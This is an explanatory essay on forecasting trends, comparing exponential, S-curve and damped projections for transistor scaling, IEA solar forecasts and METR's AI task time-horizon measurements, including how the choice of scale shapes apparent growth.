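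In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers reduce a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor. If that factor is 1.4, capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the square of the voltage by about 2, while the clock frequency can rise by a factor of 1.4 because a smaller transistor switches faster. Power per transistor is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so it halves. The transistor's area also halves, so engineers can fit twice as many on the chip and run them 1.4 times as fast without producing more heat per square centimetre. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, let chipmakers raise speed and transistor counts together for about 30 years. Designers raised clock frequency faster than the rule allowed, by about a factor of two per generation, so chips were getting hotter even before the rule failed.

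Dennard scaling failed because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, and the chip has to run well above it. Below the threshold, the transistor still leaks a little current, and each tenth of a volt cut from the threshold increases this leakage about tenfold or more. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) reports that chipmakers had difficulty going below 1 volt, and that the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

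Suppose engineers shrink a transistor by a factor of 1.4 and speed it up as before, but keep the voltage the same. It then uses as much power as the old one in half the area, so the heat per square centimetre doubles, and after three such generations it is eight times as high. Chipmakers could not keep raising clock speeds without overheating their chips, and speeds stalled at about 4 GHz between 2005 and 2007.

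The cause was known in advance. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences* quotes an early paper on scaling, which warned that the current flowing below a transistor's threshold voltage would not shrink as engineers wanted. A 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, which gave guidelines for transistors up to 2004, included a section on the same problem. An engineer who took those papers seriously could make a better forecast than any default could provide, but could not give an exact date.

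Knowing the mechanism didn't help everyone in the industry. Intel expected its Pentium 4 processor design to reach 10 GHz eventually, but it cancelled the 4 GHz version in October 2004. For decades, designers whose chips ran too hot had been able to solve the problem with smaller transistors. But in December 2006, Naffziger (2006) wrote in slides for chip designers that scaling "doesn't bail us out any more".

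### Transistor counts kept growing

After Dennard scaling ended, engineers kept making transistors smaller but could no longer run them all faster. They used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, along with circuits for graphics and other special tasks. Three chips for ordinary or early small computers show how transistor counts and processor speeds diverged.

| Chip | Year | Clock speed | Transistors |
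|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 | 1971 | 0.00074 GHz | 2,300 |
| Intel Pentium 4 | 2004 | 3.8 GHz | 125 million |
| Apple M3 Max | 2023 | About 4 GHz | 92 billion |

At the end of 2004, a forecaster who knew only the past figures had little reason to treat the trends in clock speed and transistor count differently. Both had run for 33 years since the 4004, with clock speed doubling every 2.7 years and the transistor count every 2.1 years. The Lindy rule gave each trend a median end date of 2037 and a 3% chance of stopping within a year. The clock speed trend stopped almost at once, but the transistor count kept doubling every two years over the next 19 years.

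Extrapolating the exponential trends gave 66 billion transistors for 2023, which was somewhat too low, and a clock speed of 514 GHz, more than 100 times too high. The only way to tell the trends apart in advance was to ask what each one depended on, since faster clocks needed lower voltages and higher transistor counts did not.

This matters for AI because training a neural network consists mostly of simple calculations that many circuits can do at the same time. AI developers could therefore benefit from the growth in transistor counts after 2005, even though individual circuits ran hardly any faster. A forecaster who measured computing progress by clock speed would have expected these gains to take much longer.

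### Sixty years of Moore's law

Moore's law originally described the number of components on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that this number had doubled roughly every year since 1959, and predicted that it would keep doing so for ten years. In 1975 he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. Growth has stayed fairly close to that pace since, so the trend has lasted more than 65 years.

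People have predicted the end of Moore's law for much of that time. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research joked that the number of people predicting its death doubles every two years. An article by the chip company Rambus, which cites the researchers Yakun Sophia Shao and David Brooks, describes the end as near. Moore said in 2015 that he expected the law to die within a decade or so.

The sceptics had good reasons, and some of the slowing they expected has arrived. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a single piece of silicon about as large as chipmaking machines can print. Its 2024 successor, the B200, has 208 billion on two such pieces joined together. Each piece has 104 billion, so the count per piece grew 30% in two years instead of doubling. The total per product is still on the old trend, but the number per unit of area is growing much more slowly.

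Each doubling has also required much more research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up the pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat progress as proportional to research effort multiplied by each researcher's productivity, which by their estimate had fallen by a factor of 18. With only as many researchers as in the early 1970s, the latest doubling would have taken about 36 years instead of two.

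Chipmakers could afford to keep increasing their research effort for half a century because it grew by only about 7% a year and each generation of chips opened up larger markets. Spending on AI has been growing many times faster, and nobody could sustain that rate for as long.

### Solar power and the flat projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries on energy, publishes projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted its solar power projections alongside the capacity that the world installed each year. The line for actual additions, measured in gigawatts (GW), climbs steeply. The IEA's projections branch off from that line, and most are nearly flat.

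24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) reports Hoekstra's conclusion that every edition of the IEA's projections since 2002 had assumed the solar sector would hardly grow or would even shrink. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then drew much the same flat line from there.

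When annual additions are flat, total capacity rises in a straight line, as it does around the inflection point of an S-curve. So each year the IEA's projections in effect placed the inflection point at the present. The table shows some of these projections, including a few more recent than Hoekstra's best-known charts.

| Published | Kind of projection | Annual additions projected | Actual additions |
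|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | Outlook scenario | About 50 GW, with growth levelling off from 2017 | About 75 GW in 2016 |
| November 2018 | Outlook scenario | A steady decline to 90 GW by 2035 | More than 600 GW in 2025 |
| October 2025 | Five-year forecast | Nearly 600 GW in 2025, then slightly less until 2028 | More than 600 GW in 2025, about 550 GW expected in 2026 |
| November 2025 | Outlook scenario | About 540 GW a year until 2035 | About 550 GW expected in 2026 |

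The figures for early 2016 come from ScienceAlert. The outcome matches the 50% growth that the IEA's *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* (2017) reported. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) covers the 2018 edition. The last two rows rely on pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) and TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*.

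### The agency's defence

The IEA replies that critics misread its *Outlook*. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that "none of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast". Each scenario works out what would follow from certain assumptions. The Current Policies Scenario includes only laws and measures already in force, and assumes that governments continue them without strengthening them. The Stated Policies Scenario adds announced plans, after the IEA has judged how likely governments are to carry them out. The IEA acknowledges that its Current Policies Scenario tends to show new technologies spreading more slowly than they have in recent years, because it assumes that obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance slow them down.

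This scenario is reasonable to publish because a government that wants to know whether its present laws are enough needs a projection that leaves out future laws. If governments then pass new subsidies, the scenario will turn out too low, but this is not an error because it assumed no new laws.

In a 2020 opinion piece in pv magazine USA, *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth*, Hoekstra objects that the defence only works if governments added large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, accepts that scenarios aren't forecasts but argues that they must be plausible to be useful in practice. Scenarios that err in the same direction for more than 15 years are hard to defend as plausible.

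The IEA's defence also doesn't cover its five-year reports, which it does present as forecasts. Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed* found the same pattern in those reports for renewable energy as a whole. They consistently showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady at a lower rate, while actual growth kept increasing. The IEA did learn from its errors, but slowly. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reports that the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% in May 2021, only six months after its previous forecast.

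### The year the slowdown came

Writing about Hoekstra's chart in May 2026, Alexander said that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year. That was already out of date. Annual additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to figures from the industry group SolarPower Europe in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

Annual solar additions are falling in 2026. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW, 14% less than the year before, and that the research company BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from the 649 GW it expected as recently as August. Analysts disagree about how unusual such a fall is. The IEA calls it the first in more than a decade and SolarPower Europe the first in over 20 years, but *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (Power Technology, 2026) cites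 a GlobalData count that puts the previous fall in 2018.

They don't agree on the level either. In April the IEA put 2025 additions at 605 GW, as pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reported, and in November it put them at 634 GW. SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is almost as large as the growth SolarPower Europe measured over the year.

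Most of the fall is in China, which installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity in 2025. That June, the Chinese government stopped guaranteeing new projects a fixed price and made them compete in auctions. *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports that Chinese additions in the first nine months of 2026 were almost 55% lower than a year earlier. That comparison exaggerates the change, because developers had rushed to finish projects before the new rules began. BloombergNEF expects a 37% fall for the full year.

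Besides the change of policy, which is not a physical limit, solar also faced a market that was filling up. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) describes a midday glut of power that has spread from Asia to Brazil and much of Europe. Solar panels all produce at the same hours, so each new one earns less unless someone builds storage or power lines with it. Solar supplies only 9% of the world's electricity, so growth slowed long before the technology came close to supplying the whole market.

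The IEA arguably deserves some credit for predicting the slowdown, although it had been projecting one for years, as the UN demographers had with birth rates. Its October 2025 forecast gave specific reasons, including a slowdown in China, and got the direction right when others expected more growth, but it underestimated the size of the drop.

The IEA's latest forecast again has annual solar additions staying nearly flat. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports a total of 3,600 GW for 2026 to 2031, or about 600 GW a year. This time BloombergNEF's forecast is similar, at 658 GW for 2030 compared with the IEA's 632 GW.

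Even now, a simple logistic curve would probably be misleading. If additions peaked in 2025, the curve's inflection point was at about 3,000 GW of global solar power, so it would level off at about 6,000 GW. SolarPower Europe's middle scenario passes that level by 2030, despite the slowdown.

### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts for all four trends, with two dates for airspeed. The solar forecast starts at the beginning of 2016, when annual additions had grown from about 1.4 GW to 50 GW in ten years. For the Lindy rule, the table dates the solar trend from 2000, when Germany began to guarantee high prices for solar power.

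| Trend and period of the forecast | Lindy rule: median end | Exponential trend | S-curve | Damped trend | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record, 1939 to 1965 | 1971 | 2,860 km/h | 1,410 km/h | 1,160 km/h | 3,332 km/h; last record in 1976 |
| Airspeed record, 1965 to 2026 | 2023 | 93,600 km/h | 6,660 km/h | 5,420 km/h | 3,530 km/h; last record in 1976 |
| Clock speed, 2004 to 2023 | 2037 | 514 GHz | 7.6 GHz | 29 GHz | About 4 GHz; stalled from about 2005 |
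| Transistors per chip, 2004 to 2023 | 2037 | 66 billion | 0.25 billion | 1.6 billion | 92 billion; still growing |
| Yearly solar additions, 2016 to 2025 | 2032 | 1,790 GW | 100 GW | 407 GW | 605 to 664 GW; falling in 2026 |

The exponential trend came closest twice, the damped trend twice and the S-curve once. The largest errors came from the exponential trend where growth stopped and from the S-curve where growth continued. For solar power, the damped trend did well partly because growth had already slowed. An exponential based only on growth since 2010 would also have given a little over 400 GW.

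Four hand-picked cases cannot give a base rate, meaning the share of trends that end within a given time. People discuss these trends because they ran for so long or stopped so abruptly, and both sides of the argument pick the ones that suit them. The starting dates for the forecasts were also chosen with hindsight. In 1990 Intel's fastest 486 processor ran at 33 megahertz, and extending the exponential trend from there gave about 650 megahertz for 2004, which was six times too low. The forecast from 2004 was more than 100 times too high.

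## The dispute over the growth of AI task length

METR's time horizon allows a fairer test of trend continuation against S-curve saturation than older data on aircraft and processors, because forecasters published their curves before anyone knew the outcome. By early 2026, researchers had extrapolated the time horizon both as a straight line on a logarithmic chart and as an S-curve, and Ajeya Cotra had published a forecast for the end of the year. Within months, the time horizons of new models showed how far off each forecast was.

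### From passes and failures to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues built the first version from 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, most of the others take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded.

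Each model then tries each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task for a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For the models in the first study, the 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A β of 0.86 makes it five times shorter. A model with that β would succeed 36% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, and 12% of the time on tasks ten times as long.

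In March 2025, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these horizons and found a doubling time of seven months. The extended line was projected to reach month-long tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of this line than in any single model's time horizon, because most measurement errors affect all the models similarly. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI given their length, every model's measured horizon would be too long, which would raise the whole line without making it steeper.

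There were early signs that a seven-month doubling time was too slow. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was further above the trend line than chance would easily explain. That August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimated task length for GPT-4 and raised it for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the slope depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

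### An inflection point in June 2025

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the curve had already begun to flatten. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and found an inflection point of 6 June 2025. METR had reported that this kind of fit put the inflection point far in the future.

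That date also implies a ceiling of about twice the horizon at the time. METR originally estimated the horizon at 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the implied ceiling was about three and a half hours.

METR had already measured a longer horizon than that in December 2025, when it put Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, but that model is not among the 15. The 95% interval started at 110 minutes, so this result alone couldn't rule out the ceiling, but including it would almost certainly have moved the inflection point later.

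The second model in the paper treats a horizon as the product of two technologies:

horizon = c × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

The terms "base" and "reasoning" are separate logistic curves over time, and c and g are constants. For a model without reasoning training, the bracket equals 1. In the fit, the base curve has its inflection point at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve has its own at 6 June 2026. On this account, base models stalled because further scaling cost too much, and reasoning then sustained overall progress. Without another breakthrough of similar size, the combined curve flattens. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether one is coming.

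They also prove that a product of logistic curves grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off, but the proof uses a simpler formula than the one they fitted. The proportional growth rate of a plain product is the sum of its factors' growth rates. Each logistic curve's rate falls from the start, so the product's rate can only fall too. In the fitted formula, growth can speed up because the bracketed term starts to grow only when reasoning models arrive. The theorem therefore supports an eventual plateau but can't explain the faster growth since 2024.

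Ge and colleagues write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. That is a fair defence against being held to their exact dates. But they also write that the data do not support exponential growth even over shorter periods. In the version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, they replaced the question in the title with an assertion, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They also call there for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. Later results can count against the claim that growth is not exponential, even if nobody meant June 2025 as a prediction.

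### Minutes or logarithms

The early inflection point is due in large part to how Ge and colleagues measured error. They chose the logistic curve with the smallest squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon.

Suppose a curve predicts half the measured horizon for every model. On a logarithmic scale, the errors are all equal. In ordinary time, the error is one second for GPT-2, less than three minutes for GPT-4 and almost an hour and a half for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because the fit squares the errors, the newest model counts about a thousand times as much as GPT-4 and 27 million times as much as GPT-2. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determine the shape of the curve.

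Those models also have the least certain horizons. METR's 95% interval was 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4. The interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is more than 40 times as wide in minutes, yet the fit in minutes gives that model far more weight. The two intervals are about equally wide in proportion, which is the usual reason for working in logarithms.

A curve fitted by measuring errors in minutes can be far off for early models. For example, a logistic curve with a ceiling of three and a half hours and an inflection point in June 2025 can pass through the 173 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That curve gives about seven seconds for March 2023, but METR's original estimate for GPT-4, released that month, was more than five minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of nearly 50, yet the difference is only about five minutes, so it hardly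 affects the fit.

A forecaster could reasonably give more weight to results from 2025 than to those from 2019. The simpler way to do this is to drop the older models and still fit the trend to the logarithm of task length. On METR's original tasks, fitting only the models since 2024 gives a doubling time of 109 days, which is faster than the earlier growth.

The paper's comparison of errors doesn't settle the matter either. The logistic curve typically misses a horizon by about 5 minutes, the two-part model by 14 and METR's exponential by 18, but METR didn't fit its curve to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues also tried the two-part model with exponentials in place of S-curves, and it misses by 54 minutes. That version includes a plain exponential as a special case, so it should have done at least as well as METR's if both had been fitted to minimise the same kind of error. Ge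 and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they measured all of these errors on the same 15 AI models they used to fit the curves.

Newer data had the same problem. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's revised results. The curves predicted held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly, so only results from new AI models could distinguish between them.

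### Twelve hours, then sixteen

The first new model, Claude Opus 4.6, came the same month. METR estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours on 20 February, then cut the estimate to 12 hours in March. METR (2026) explained that a penalty term in the fitting procedure had made every model's success curve too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

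The table compares these results with straight lines that start from the revised estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, five hours and twenty minutes in November 2025.

| Model | METR's estimate | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 89 days | Ceiling of the single S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 7 hours | 9.6 hours | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 16 hours or more | 8.6 hours | 15 hours | About 3.5 hours |

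The S-curve was fitted to results from METR's older tasks, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it. The largest upward revision for any model was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the curve's ceiling by 55% gives about five and a half hours, close to the bottom of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6. That result alone might be due to chance, but Mythos Preview was further above the ceiling.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by Scott Alexander, ranks this forecast first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame", ahead of the solar and birth rate projections. The single S-curve deserved that ranking, but the two-part model was less clearly wrong in the spring, because its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and METR's exponential was also too low. The two-part model projected a plateau after that, but in November Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time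 at 3.6 months, so growth had not flattened as projected.

Damping would not have helped, because the results were above both straight lines and a damped trend is always lower than the line it starts from.

The evidence against the seven-month line is weaker than the 12-hour figure suggests. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to seven hours and 11 minutes, almost exactly on the 196-day line. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The difference came mainly from a few research problems on which the model did very well, which shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon at the top of the range.

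The estimate of a long horizon can also fall when a model does better. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happens because occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. It thinks correcting for errors in task length might shorten the longest horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

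So the February result could have occurred with task length still doubling every seven months. The case for a faster trend rests on the combined evidence of METR's results for models since 2024, Mythos Preview, the November update and measures that don't use human times.

### Cotra's 24 hours

In January, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, which allowed a little for the faster recent pace. She gave a 60% chance that the figure would be between about 15 and 40 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours.

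Cotra relied more on the raw results than on the 12-hour estimate, which she did not take literally. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December.

Her two forecasts roughly match different doubling times. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, a doubling every 89 days gives a task length of about 120 hours at the end of 2026, while a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reported in November, gives about 68 hours. If 68 hours is right, her January median was too low by a factor of almost three, the result is well outside her range, and her March guess was too high. This is hard to confirm because METR's original suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

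She was right to allow for the faster pace, but she allowed too little. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, while a doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. Small adjustments to the median can't account for a difference that large, and a range of 15 to 40 hours left little room for the possibility that the faster pace was real.

### Eight curves, none of them an S-curve

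In April 2026 Epoch AI compared growth curves by their errors on models that had not been used to fit them, a test the February paper lacked. Epoch AI used four measures: its own ability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

To imitate real forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the time horizons of models released up to January 2024 and measured its errors on models released in the next six months. It then added one more model to the data, fitted the curve again and repeated the test until the data ran out.

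Progress on three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight line since 2023. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit these measures best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line fit best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend would be hard to detect.

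The eight curves were a single line, a pair of lines, a line with one possible break, and five curves that bend upwards. None was an S-curve, so Epoch AI's result can't show that an S-curve would have forecast badly. It does provide some evidence about a slowdown, because the pair of lines and the line with a break could both have turned flatter. On three measures, the second line of the pair was steeper than the first.

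Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both separate reasoning models from other models and attribute the recent gains to reasoning. They disagree about whether the gains from reasoning have started to slow, and 18 months of data provide little evidence either way. Fitting two lines also depends on hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 had no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

### Do errors in the human times matter?

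ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested in November whether the trend could come from METR's estimates of how long people take on each task. METR averages the times of successful attempts and treats its estimate for each task as exact, even when few people tried the task or nobody finished it. ErnestScribbler instead carried the uncertainty in those estimates through the whole calculation.

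Taking failed human attempts into account made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%. An error that affects all task lengths in the same proportion shifts every horizon by the same factor, so the slope of the trend doesn't change.

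An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data. More skilled people would have finished sooner, making the hard tasks look shorter than they are. METR's estimates of the newest models' horizons would then be too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

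Another reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also does not dispute the exponential growth, but finds that the same proportional increase in horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The leading models took about two years to make the first increase and less than one year to make the second. This evidence suggests that the speed-up in 2025 was larger than the horizons alone indicate.

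The doubling-time estimates of seven months and 3.6 months differ mainly because forecasters include different years, and growth was faster in recent years. A 10% uncertainty is too small to explain the difference. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, addresses the separate question of whether the horizons measure real work, citing much shorter horizons from inside OpenAI and Google.

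On METR's scale, the S-curve began to level off too early. By April 2026 it was too low by a factor of about three, even with its ceiling raised to allow for the new tasks. The line that assumed a doubling every seven months was too low by a factor of almost two. The sceptics were right that the old trend would not continue unchanged, but it steepened instead of flattening as they had expected.

The closest forecast came from extending the growth rate since 2024. Few people could have been confident in it beforehand, because it was based on two years of data and one version of the task suite.

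## How the choice of measure decides the shape of the curve

Forecasters tested the straight line and the S-curve on METR's time horizon, but progress across the same AI models follows a different curve when measured on another scale. A benchmark score can flatten while ability keeps rising steadily, and a steady rise on one scale can be exponential growth on another.

### A steady rise that looks like an S-curve

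Test designers often link ability to scores with the formula

p = 1/(1 + e^(-a(θ - b)))

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The formula is the logistic curve again, with ability in place of time.

Suppose ability rises by exactly two points a year, a is 1, and researchers have three benchmarks with difficulties of 2, 5 and 8.

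| Year | Ability | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 88% | 27% | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| 4 | 8 | 99.8% | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.97% | 99.3% | 88% |

On the medium benchmark, the yearly gains are 4, 22, 46, 22 and 4 percentage points. A forecaster with only those scores might conclude in year 4 that progress was ending, although ability was rising as fast as before.

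Researchers can avoid this mistake by running the formula backwards:

θ = b + ln(p/(1 - p))/a

The year 3 model scores 73% on the medium benchmark, which gives an ability of 5 + 1 = 6, and 12% on the hard benchmark, which gives 8 - 2 = 6. Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, but researchers can estimate the gap between two benchmarks from models that take both. If a model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the medium one, the medium benchmark is three points harder. Researchers can therefore keep adding harder benchmarks to the same scale, and the ability index rises for as long as the models improve.

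Harder benchmarks have to be available before models approach 100% on the existing ones, because errors in very high scores distort the estimated ability more. An error of one percentage point shifts the estimate by 0.04 if the true score is 50%, but by 0.7 if it is 98%.

Epoch AI built a mathematics index similar to its general Epoch Capabilities Index by combining question-by-question results from benchmarks that range from school competitions to research-level problems. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, to match the general index, but it could equally have set those scores to 0 and 1.

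### METR's suite ran short of tasks

The time horizon has no maximum, but METR's original tasks are at most 30 hours long, so the suite can saturate much as a benchmark does. With the β of 0.86 used earlier, doubling the horizon from one hour to two raises the success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to 64%. Doubling it from 16 hours to 32 raises the success rate on those tasks only from 92% to 95%, a difference that a few lucky or unlucky attempts could hide.

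AI progress continued after the test ran out of sufficiently long tasks. In March 2026 Cotra pointed to AI agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take a person many weeks or months. METR added the last model to its original plot in May, and its November update includes tasks that take people far longer.

### Linear in ability, exponential in hours

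METR's formula for the chance of success, 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), is the ability formula in different notation. Written with logarithms, it becomes

chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(-β(ln h - ln t)))

The model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon h, and the task's difficulty is the logarithm of its length t. Adding a fixed amount to ability therefore multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. In the example with three benchmarks, gaining two points of ability a year would multiply the horizon by 7.4 annually. The same progress can appear as a straight line on an ability index and as exponential growth in time horizon.

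The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. The last of the three increases is by far the largest in minutes (3.5, 36 and 140) but the smallest in doublings (3, 3.3 and 2.2).

Ability has no natural unit, so neither picture is the true one. Researchers can check that two lengths are equal by holding the same rod against both, but they have no similar way to check that two gaps in ability are equal. Suppose one researcher records ability as θ and another records it as 2^θ. They rank every model in the same order and, with suitably adjusted formulas, predict the same score on every test. Yet if the first finds steady progress, the second finds exponential growth. The logistic formula fixes the spacing on an ability index, but researchers chose that formula, and other S-shaped functions can fit test scores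 about as well.

Some findings hold on every scale. If models stop improving, every curve goes flat. A sudden change of pace also still shows up after a smooth change of scale, because the rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor. The acceleration that came with reasoning models is therefore better evidence of a real change in pace than a gentle upward bend would be. A forecast that AI will complete a particular task by 2028 also means the same thing on any scale.

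### From two minutes to thirty

Hours of human work measure how long a task takes people, which doesn't always track how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty largely from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time, whereas METR assumes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

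The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and nearly straight elsewhere, so equal multiples of the horizon are not equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian checked the result by fitting the curve to four-fifths of the task families and predicting the rest. The curve beat the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures, mostly because it predicted better for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

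The flat stretch makes some of METR's horizons wrong in minutes but hardly changes the shape of its published trend. METR's fit uses each model's results on every task, so it comes close to measuring overall ability, which it then converts to minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their own ability scores, the scores explained 99.6% of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons.

Longer tasks could be a bigger problem. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with the logarithm of the time humans need once tasks take more than a day. If a month-long project is only slightly harder for AI than a week-long one, the horizon could jump from a week to a month with little improvement in ability. If it is much harder, the horizon could stall even while ability rises steadily.

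How long a task takes people is also a worse guide to AI success outside software. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on video-understanding tasks, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a well-known set of mathematical programming problems and recommends reading the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, since they depend on the kind of task and on whose solving times are used.

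### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

Naam argues that time horizons inferred from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He converted models' scores on the Epoch index into METR-style time horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

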